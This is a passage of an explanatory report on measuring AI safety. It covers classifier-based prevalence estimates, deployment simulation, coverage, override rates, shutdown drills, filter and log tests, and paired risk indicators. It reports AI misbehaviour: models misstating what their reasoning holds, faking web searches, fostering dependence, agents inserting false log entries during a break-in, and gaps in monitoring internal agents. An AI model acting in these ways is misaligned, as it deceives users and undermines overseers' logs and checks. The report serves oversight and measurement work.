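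Such a classifier works for common behaviours. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that its AI judges agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time. If their sensitivity and specificity were both 86%, a flagged share of 36% would mean a true share of about 31%, a modest correction. The same judges would be useless for a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, because nearly all the conversations they flagged would be false positives.

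The correction also fails when the classifier is barely better than guessing, because the formula's denominator is then small and the estimate becomes unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by ten points. Reusing the correction for a new chatbot also assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on the new chatbot's answers, so the company should check this after each update.

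A classifier may flag a low share of cases because it misses most of the harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions for real customers and had a sensitivity of only about 20%. If a judge like this flagged one case in ten, and every flag was right, the true share would be between 29% and 56%. The paper offers this range only as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity to patterns of failure, not to individual turns. In one part of the study the judge flagged no cases, but that result gives almost no information about how many failures there were.

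### Finding rare behaviours

The company could have people read a random sample of conversations instead of using the classifier. If 0.25% of conversations were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain two or three harmful ones on average, with an 8% chance of containing none. Estimating the prevalence to within about 20% of its true value takes roughly 100 harmful cases, which means reading about 40,000 conversations. For a behaviour that occurs in four of every 100,000 conversations, the same precision requires reading about 2.5 million.

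It is much cheaper for people to check the flags. In the example, the classifier flags about 5,000 conversations a month, of which 2,000 are harmful. If people read 500 of the flagged conversations and confirm 200, then 40% of flags are right, and the prevalence is

0.5% × 40% / 80% = 0.25%.

The interval is 0.22% to 0.28% if the sensitivity is 80%. These 500 labels give a narrower interval than the 10,000 did, because the company no longer needs to know the specificity.

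It still needs the classifier's sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the 500 harmful conversations the classifier missed are scattered among 995,000 unflagged ones. A targeted sample helps. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged conversations mention self-harm, including 400 of the 500 missed cases. Reading 500 of those 10,000 at random would turn up about 20 harmful ones. Each conversation read represents 20, so the estimate for this group is 20 × 20 = 400 missed cases.

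If people read 1,000 of the other 985,000 conversations and find nothing harmful, the rule of three implies that there could still be nearly 3,000 missed cases. Targeted sampling is good at finding harm where the company expects it, but it provides much weaker evidence that there is none elsewhere.

A company also can't estimate how common a behaviour is if it hasn't thought of that behaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to look for such behaviours. A reasoning model is used to analyse users' responses to the chatbot, both to detect that something went wrong and to identify what it was. The company can then define the behaviour and start counting it.

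### OpenAI's mental-health figures

The best-known prevalence estimates for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

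In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% meant 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, 0.15% meant 1.2 million.

These figures measure how many users may be in distress, not how often ChatGPT answers them badly. For bad answers, OpenAI gave only relative changes. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic. A 65% cut could take the rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so readers can't tell from the reduction alone how often the updated model still answers badly.

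OpenAI warned that its prevalence estimates might change significantly, and that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. It gave no uncertainty intervals and no error rates for its classifier. False positives affect the user figures more than the message figures, because each user sends many messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a user sends 50 messages a week, about 0.5% of users with no sign of distress would get at least one false flag, more than three times OpenAI's 0.15%. OpenAI may well have extra checks that prevent this, and missed cases would make its estimates too low.

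Human labels are also imperfect. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated its 2025 user figures. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a new set of test conversations, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If the 2025 rates still held, at least 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at least 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

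### Bad answers in real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring misbehaviour itself. The OpenAI team had AI graders check about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5 for 20 kinds of bad answer. It also tried to predict the rates for GPT-5.4 from conversations with the previous version. Rates for five of the 20 kinds are below, per 100,000 answers.

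| What the model does | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encourages harmful dependence on the chatbot | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| States something as true that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

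The drop in unsafe help with self-harm may be due to chance. In a sample of 700,000 answers, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means about 26 cases, and the interval around that rate, roughly 2.4 to 5.4, includes the earlier rate. The rise in encouraging dependence is too large to be due to chance. But the model may not be the only cause, since Williams and colleagues found that many rates varied considerably from week to week while the same model was in use.

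These rates and the 2025 figures come from sources that use different definitions, models and samples of users, so dividing the rates by the figures does not show how often a user in distress gets a bad answer. For emotional reliance, the division would give 32.1 bad answers for every 30 messages that show heightened attachment, or 107%, which is impossible.

### Predicting misbehaviour from past conversations

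Williams and colleagues made the predictions with a method they call "deployment simulation". They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write its own. Graders then checked the new answers. A company can use the method before release, and anyone can later compare the prediction with what happened.

For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for those tests. But its predicted rates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. It predicted that encouraging dependence would fall slightly, but the rate rose two and a half times, and it underestimated the calculator trick by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of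 the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, some of which they have since fixed. They had also revised the method after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, usually give results from tests that use prompts that previously led models to misbehave. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average use. In data from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the hard prompts about graphic violence, but to only about 0.014% of messages in real use. For non-violent crime, the rate was zero on the hard prompts and 0.0114% in real use, so a system card can report a score of zero for something that happens every day.

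Using real conversations in a test also makes it harder for a model to recognise the test. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

Simulating an agent is harder because its next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' replies. They gave this model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past replies. When an AI judge was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

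None of this helps much with the rarest failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't repeat these measurements because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details and published only totals. These protections are sensible, but they prevent anyone outside OpenAI from relabeling a sample to check whether the graders were right.

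One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. When Williams and colleagues based their simulation on it, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat simulation was right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. An outside researcher could use WildChat for a rough comparison of models, but its conversations came from ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

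Outsiders can also write their own prompts. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, a US nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters really ask. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). About a third of Claude's answers on voting had errors of this kind, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

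McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that part of the research used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the developer interface and the website and found them similar. The objection is fair in principle, since a chatbot's website can add instructions and filters that the developer interface lacks. But missing safeguards seem unlikely to explain a wrong registration deadline, and the nonprofit's comparison, if sound, resolves most of the objection.

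The 13.9% is an error rate for a set of test questions. It doesn't measure how many voters got a wrong answer, which also depends on how often people ask such questions, and only the companies know that. Anthropic said that about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September asked whom or what to vote for. That is a different question from how to register, so the figure doesn't show how many people saw the errors.

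Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a chatbot can lower its error rate by refusing difficult questions. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A tester should therefore report the refusal rate along with the error rate.

The products also change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around February 2, 2026, partway through the study. Answers can also differ between users, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. A test from a few new accounts may therefore miss what long-standing users see.

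### Coverage as an indicator

Even the company that runs a chatbot sees only part of its use. The rates from Williams and colleagues exclude business customers, developers' applications, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who opted out. Some of these may have quite different rates, since people might, for example, choose temporary chats for subjects they don't want stored.

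A company should therefore track coverage as an indicator with its own threshold. Suppose a company offers its model in three ways.

| Product | Share of all conversations | Share open to monitoring | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Service for business customers | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Agents | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Coverage is 59%. If the classifier catches 80% of the harm in the conversations it monitors, and harm is equally common in monitored and unmonitored conversations, the company detects about 47% of all harm. If prevalence is 0.25% in monitored conversations but 1% in the rest, overall prevalence is about 0.56%, more than twice the measured figure.

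The company should also break coverage down by product, because one misbehaving agent can do more damage than many bad chat answers. In this example, the 59% total doesn't show that half of the agents' work goes unmonitored. The threshold should be much higher for agents that can move money or delete files than for a chatbot that recommends recipes.

The right level also depends on the purpose. A random sample of 1% of conversations can be enough to estimate a common behaviour, but it will miss 99% of emergencies. To catch those, a company needs to check every conversation automatically and have enough people to act on the results. The summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. Companies should therefore report the share of flags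 a person reviews in time, as well as the share of conversations the software scans.

Companies can overestimate how much of their models' activity they have checked. Anthropic's first search for past break-ins by its models missed a set of records, as described earlier. In 2026 an outside review by METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring.

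A fall in coverage can also make prevalence look lower. If half of the people who misuse a chatbot move from the monitored app to an unmonitored service, the measured prevalence falls by about half while the harm stays the same.

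## Near misses, human overrides and tests of safeguards

An AI agent that pays invoices might run for years without a serious loss, and its operator could infer little from that record about the chance of one next year. Operators therefore also count events they expect to come before harm, such as near misses, corrections by staff and safeguards that fail when tested. These events are more common than serious losses, so they produce usable numbers sooner. The approach assumes that frequent small events share causes with rare large ones.

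### Heinrich's ratio

The best-known version of this assumption comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for a US insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in the same proportion.

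Later researchers couldn't check Heinrich's ratio because his original records are not available. No single ratio could fit every hazard, since a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill someone than a slip on a wet floor. Adding together incidents from different hazards can therefore badly mislead a manager.

Suppose that in a year the invoice agent nearly files an invoice in the wrong folder 300 times and nearly pays the wrong account 10 times. Suppose also that there is one severe loss for every 3,000 filing near misses and one for every 20 payment near misses. The company should then expect 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 severe losses a year. Halving the filing near misses would reduce total near misses by 48%, from 310 to 160, but would reduce expected severe losses by only 8%, from 0.6 to 0.55.

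A near miss is most informative when it follows the same path as a disaster and only luck or the last safeguard prevents harm, as when a payment to a fraudster fails because the account happens to be closed. For near misses to be useful as an indicator, the share of such events that end in harm and people's willingness to report them also have to stay fairly stable. These conditions are easier to meet when the events all involve one kind of hazard. In the US mine research described earlier, near misses helped to predict fatal events the following year.

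The ratio of minor to serious accidents for one kind of operator may not apply to another. Human drivers have many minor scrapes for every fatal crash. A self-driving car might park perfectly and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry, so having few scrapes would be weak evidence that it rarely makes fatal mistakes.

### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements each year to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement is a switch from self-driving to manual control, usually because a safety driver takes over. Disengagement counts are a rough measure of near misses. The DMV says the reports for December 2024 to November 2025 cover more than 9 million test miles.

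Journalists and investors often ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement, but the companies didn't all count the same thing. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered cases in which the technology failed or the driver had to take immediate control for safety. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one. Companies could easily have interpreted the rule differently too, since the regulator's own description doesn't match it.

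Companies also tested on different roads and gave their drivers different instructions. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's cars get into 60 situations that need a human to step in.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Situations that needed a takeover | 60 | 60 |
| Driver took over | 58 | 45 |
| Driver failed to take over | 2 | 15 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 40 | 5 |
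| All disengagements | 98 | 50 |

Company B appears to be about twice as good, although its technology is no better and its drivers missed 15 dangerous situations instead of 2. The most dangerous events in road testing are those in which the driver should have taken over and didn't, and these lowered the count of takeovers. A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, or by testing on empty roads.

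The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. A background paper for a California State Assembly (2026) hearing calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The DMV dropped disengagement reports because it no longer considered them the most meaningful measure of safety. The reasons for this change are sound, even though the industry had asked for it.

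Companies must now report their test mileage every month, along with several kinds of event. For cars with a safety driver, they report takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. For driverless cars, they report immobilisations. They must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second.

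Sensors can measure braking without anyone having to judge whether a takeover was necessary, which makes the figures easier to compare. But hard braking can be the right response, as when a child runs into the road, and a car that doesn't notice the child produces no braking event. The DMV raised its original threshold partly because reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. To reduce the burden on companies, it also dropped a requirement to describe the causes of each braking event, which will make it harder to separate good reactions from bad ones.

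Companies can still interpret "system failure" differently in their reports. If a car with no faulty parts misjudges a gap in traffic and its driver takes over, one company might call this a system failure and another might not. The reports also don't count situations that safety drivers missed. The rules gave companies 120 days to prepare. If that period ran from adoption, reporting began in late August 2026, so even the earliest data covers only a few months.

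California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the department can now restrict where, when and how many of a company's cars may drive. In November the department banned Waymo's cars from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo has a low rate of serious-injury crashes, but its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so that rate doesn't establish whether the freeway ban was justified.

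### What an override rate measures

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that people change. Overrides include a safety driver taking the wheel, a nurse changing the priority that triage software gave a message, and a loan officer approving an application the software rejected. The rate is very easy to collect, but it depends on the people as much as on the system.

Suppose staff at the clinic review 1,000 of the software's decisions each month, and the override rate falls from 9.8% to 5.9%. The fall has two possible explanations.

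| | Before | If the software improved | If staff paid less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 80 | 40 | 41 |
| Correct decisions overridden | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| Override rate | 9.8% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 20 | 10 | 59 |

The clinic would see the same override rate in both cases, but patients would face nearly six times as many uncorrected errors in the second. A high rate is also ambiguous. If staff override 30% of decisions, the software may be wrong that often, or staff may distrust it and replace good decisions with their own.

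Human reviewers may become less attentive and accept a computer's output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong.

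Training doesn't reliably prevent people from following wrong AI advice. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, their scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower on average. The trial was small and used written cases, so the effect could be larger or smaller when doctors diagnose real patients.

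People can also reject a system's output too readily. Alert fatigue sets in when so many warnings are unnecessary that people stop reading them. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 drug-safety alerts at US outpatient clinics and found that prescribers overrode 53% of them. Reviewers judged only about half of those overrides appropriate, so prescribers wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all alerts. A hospital could cut its override rate by making alerts harder to dismiss. This might prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also slow down every doctor who was right to dismiss an alert.

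### Planted errors and appeals

An operator can measure how attentive its staff are by planting cases with known answers. Airport security agencies do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. The clinic could add 100 wrong decisions to the nurses' queue and, before any patient is affected, remove those the nurses accept. If the nurses catch 80, the 95% interval for their detection rate is 71% to 87%. If they catch only 41 of another 100 the next quarter, the interval is 31% to 51%, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

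The clinic should also plant correct decisions, to measure how often nurses override those. With *r* as the override rate, *d* as the share of wrong decisions that staff override and *f* as the share of correct decisions that they override, the software's error rate is

(*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the example, *r* is 5.9% and *f* is 2%. If *d* is still 80%, the software's error rate is 5%, half of what it was. If *d* has fallen to 41%, the error rate is still 10%. Operators apply the same correction for a classifier's mistakes when they estimate prevalence, and it becomes unstable in the same way when *d* is close to *f*.

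Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, or the nurses can recognise them by their format, the detection rate will look too high. People also tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, so a queue with many planted errors can make staff more alert than usual. A robotaxi company could use the same method to test its remote workers with recordings of stopped school buses, mixed with similar scenes in which the car may proceed.

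Appeals provide a separate check, because a second person reviews decisions that the first reviewer accepted. When overrides fall, the software has probably improved if successful appeals also fall, but reviewers are probably missing more errors if successful appeals rise. Both conclusions assume that appealing hasn't become easier or harder.

According to the health research organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers denied in 2023. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials, or 9.6% of all denials. Many of the other denials may also have been wrong, but the 81.7% rate can't be applied to them, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some reversals also follow from new documents, so they don't show that the first reviewer made a mistake. These figures cover all denials, whether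 or not software was involved.

An operator can find some of the errors that appeals don't reveal by having an independent reviewer examine a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. The sample should include approvals, since a person who wrongly receives a loan or a prescription has little reason to complain.

### Process-safety tiers

An operator can test a safeguard at any time but has to wait for near misses and overrides to happen during ordinary work. The oil and chemical industries have a standard way to report such tests alongside actual accidents. After the Texas City explosion, the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754), which sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. The right-hand column below adapts these tiers to the invoice agent.

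| Tier | At a refinery | For an agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leak with major consequences | The agent pays a large sum to a fraudster |
| 2 | A leak with lesser consequences | It makes a small wrong payment |
| 3 | A demand on a safety system, such as a relief valve opening | The payment limit blocks a wrong transfer |
| 4 | Weak upkeep, such as overdue inspections | Filter tests are overdue or logs are missing |

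The first two tiers are lagging indicators with standard definitions, so companies can compare their results. The other two are more specific to each site and are mainly for internal use. A plant with few Tier 1 events and a rising number of Tier 3 events is relying more on its last safeguards, though, as with incident counts, the rise may only reflect better detection.

### High-energy control assessment

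A Tier 3 count leaves out hazards that had no safeguard and happened not to cause a problem. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes a measure that includes them. An observer visits a work site, lists every hazard with enough energy to kill someone, and checks whether each has a working "direct control". The score is the share of these hazards that have one.

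"High energy" means more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of a 10-kilogram object that has fallen 15 metres. Earlier research by Hallowell's group found that serious injury or death is the most likely result of contact with this much energy. A direct control must be designed for the specific hazard and must remove the energy or reduce it below 1,500 joules when workers install, check and use it properly. It must also still work if somebody makes a mistake during the job. A physical barrier can qualify, but a warning sign or a training course can't, because both depend on people never making mistakes.

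In Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's example, a crew uses a crane to lift a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds nine high-energy hazards, of which five have direct controls, for a score of 56%. The other four, including the suspended load and passing vehicles, have none, and the observer thinks a hard barricade is the only feasible remedy. The crew can see from this what to fix the same day. As an estimate of the site's general safety, a score based on nine hazards is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 21% to 86%. But Oguz Erkal and Hallowell estimate that a company making 100 observations a month could collect more than 1,000 assessments a year.

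The rule about mistakes is also useful for AI agents. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to delete customer records is like a warning sign, because the model may ignore or misread it. Read-only access to the records is like a barrier, because it works whatever the model does. Human approval would count as a barrier only if tests with planted errors showed that the reviewer reliably catches bad requests, and even then it depends on the reviewer paying attention. An operator could list every action through which an agent could cause severe harm and report the share with a control that works despite errors by both the model and its users.

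The score weights every hazard equally, so a system could score 90% even if its one uncontrolled action could empty the company's bank account. The operator should therefore publish the list of uncontrolled hazards with the score. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell also warn against using the score to compare or reward teams, because attaching incentives to any measure can lead people to misreport.

### Shutdown drills, filter tests and complete logs

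A documented control may not work in an emergency. In a shutdown drill, the operator orders a running agent to stop and measures the time until it has ended every process and cancelled every pending action. Ten successful drills are encouraging, but a system that fails a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. Drills should also take place at inconvenient times, such as at night or halfway through a large task.

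California's rules for self-driving cars set time limits that a company could test in drills. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The DMV also requires companies to describe how a car will come to a controlled stop if its driving system fails. Companies should also time real stops, because the description doesn't measure how the car performs.

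Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks 970 of 1,000 planted harmful requests, or 97%. This may be good enough against people who try once, but a determined attacker can keep rewording the request. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure will differ. An operator should report both the block rate and how many tries a skilled tester needs to get past the filter. It should also replace the test requests regularly, so that engineers can't tune the filter to them.

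Logs need testing because every later investigation depends on them. California requires a self-driving car's recorder to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Log completeness is the share of known events for which the full record exists. The operator has to get the list of known events from another source, because events missing from the log can't be found there. If a bank's records show 200 payments by the invoice agent and the agent's own log contains 190 of them, completeness is 95%, and the operator should first find out what happened in the other 10. The comparison should also cover the content of the entries, because an agent that can edit its own log could insert false ones. METR found that OpenAI's agents had done this during the Hugging Face break-in.

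### Paired indicators for frontier AI

More dangerous AI systems need stronger safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers of the most capable models measure risk and safeguards together. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, is used to estimate the level of risk. A key control indicator, such as how often people get past a model's restrictions, measures how well the safeguards work. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator paired with it must reach a matching threshold. A developer that can't meet the control threshold must pause development until it can.

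The thresholds come from the developer's risk tolerance, the level of risk it has committed not to exceed. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of a certain disaster, and a model without safeguards would create a 5% chance. The safeguards must then prevent at least 80% of that risk. If the next model would create a 20% chance, they must prevent at least 95%. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

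In an example that Campos and colleagues label as fictional, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain "security level 3" to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The security level describes how well a company protects its model from theft. Level 3 would make it harder for criminals to steal the model but wouldn't stop them from misusing it through its normal interface, so the developer would need a second control indicator for misuse. Campos and colleagues suggest a score on a test of attempts to bypass the model's restrictions, or the number of successful bypasses per month.

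The hardest step is estimating the probability of damage from a test score. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They acknowledge in a footnote that linking test results to risk in this way "remains challenging" with current methods. US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Engineers can support estimates of such failure rates with decades of data on how parts fail, but no comparable record exists for AI-enabled disasters.

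*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adopts the paired indicators as part of a standard for judging companies' safety policies. The standard makes the policies easier to compare, but its use of the indicators isn't evidence that they predict harm.

### Do these measures predict harm?

There is little direct evidence that leading indicators predict risk. Perren and colleagues note that leading indicators for automated vehicles produce much more data than collisions, but that their correlation with risk is "yet to be established" and can't be known before deployment. They therefore recommend starting to collect data as early as possible. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell likewise say that nobody had tested their own measure as a predictor when they proposed it.

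Some safeguard test results are worth acting on even without a statistical link to accidents. If an agent keeps running after the operator orders it to stop, the operator knows that the shutdown is unreliable and doesn't need to wait for a disaster to confirm the danger. The case for acting without such a link is weaker for indirect measures, such as overdue training or the number of safety meetings, because improving them may not change what happens in an emergency.

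An operator with many customers could test an indicator by recording it first and counting incidents afterwards. Suppose a company checks the filters at 400 businesses that use its chatbot and finds 100 weak and 300 strong. Over the next year, 12 of the businesses with weak filters (12%) and 9 of those with strong filters (3%) have a moderate incident. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but businesses with weak filters may also be careless in other ways. Severe incidents are too rare to compare this way, so applying the result to severe harm would again depend on the assumption behind Heinrich's ratio.

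## How indicators mislead when they are easy to measure or tied to rewards

Some indicators mislead because they never measured what matters. For example, the share of staff who have finished a safety course may have little to do with how many of a system's mistakes those staff catch. Other indicators are reasonably accurate until an organisation rewards people for improving them, as when managers whose bonuses depend on a low incident count start recording incidents as something else. These problems need different remedies, because honest reporting can make an incident count useful again but can't make course completion a measure of safety.

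### Construct validity

Safety, like intelligence and fairness, is not directly observable. Social scientists call such a quality a construct and measure something observable in its place. Construct validity is the degree to which the measure captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from unfair software come from a poor match between constructs and their measures.

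One of their examples is software that US health systems use to choose the patients with the greatest needs for extra care. Many of these tools instead predict which patients will have the greatest costs, which are much easier to estimate from records. People with poor access to care have lower costs at the same level of illness, so a tool could predict costs perfectly and still choose the wrong patients. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such tool and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

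Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. This section applies them to the share of staff trained as a measure of how safely a clinic uses its triage software.

| Aspect | Question | Share of staff trained |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, trained staff should make fewer mistakes |
| Content validity | Does it cover everything relevant? | No, it leaves out the software and what staff learned |
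| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures? | Compare it with the share of planted errors each team catches |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track something else instead? | It may mostly reflect which teams have spare time |
| Predictive validity | Does it relate to outcomes outside the calculation? | Check whether teams with more training have fewer incidents later |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it behave as theories about safety suggest? | Fatigue should make work less safe, but it doesn't lower this figure |
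| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Managers may drop practical drills to make time for the course |

A measure can do well on some aspects of validity and badly on others, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. They also warn that agreement between two measures means little if nobody has validated either. A staff survey and a manager's self-assessment may agree only because both depend on what people are willing to admit.

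Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same thinking to generative AI. They separate four levels: the broad idea, an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans social groups. It might define demeaning text by a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases, and then have people or a classifier count them. If the list omits common slurs, the fault is in the definition, and a more accurate classifier won't fix it. Writing the definition down separately also lets people from the affected groups challenge it without understanding the classifier.

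This kind of checking is still uncommon. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, observes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation practice.

### Policies signed, staff trained and models documented

Company dashboards often show how many staff have signed the AI policy, how many have completed training and how many models have documentation. These figures measure activity, and they would stay the same if a hospital's triage software began to miss heart attacks. A model's documentation can also be complete but describe last year's version.

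Low values are more informative than high ones. If only 40% of a company's models have documentation, its engineers will probably struggle to repair some of the others in an emergency. A value of 100% shows only that the documents exist. To test whether the documents are useful, the company could ask engineers who don't know a system to shut it down using only its document, and record how many succeed. To test whether a policy is followed, it could check a random sample of releases for the steps the policy requires.

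Organisations that abandon a poor measure often turn to another that is easy to collect. Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025), in *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report*, surveyed 72 member companies of the Construction Safety Research Alliance. The most common measure the companies used to supplement or replace injury rates was a count of activities such as inspections and training sessions, at 47%. Only 13% actively used the alliance's tools for judging the quality of such activities.

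Companies also may not measure what they say they value. *Safety Performance Measurement in Environmental, Social & Governance Frameworks* (Hallowell, Oguz Erkal and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 reports that large companies wrote for investors and others. In 90% of them, the company named safety culture as a value, but only 15% listed safety climate, the usual survey measure of it, as a metric. The recordable injury rate appeared in 80%. More than a third mentioned leading indicators, but only three companies gave any data on them. The sample wasn't random, so the percentages may not hold for other companies.

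### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

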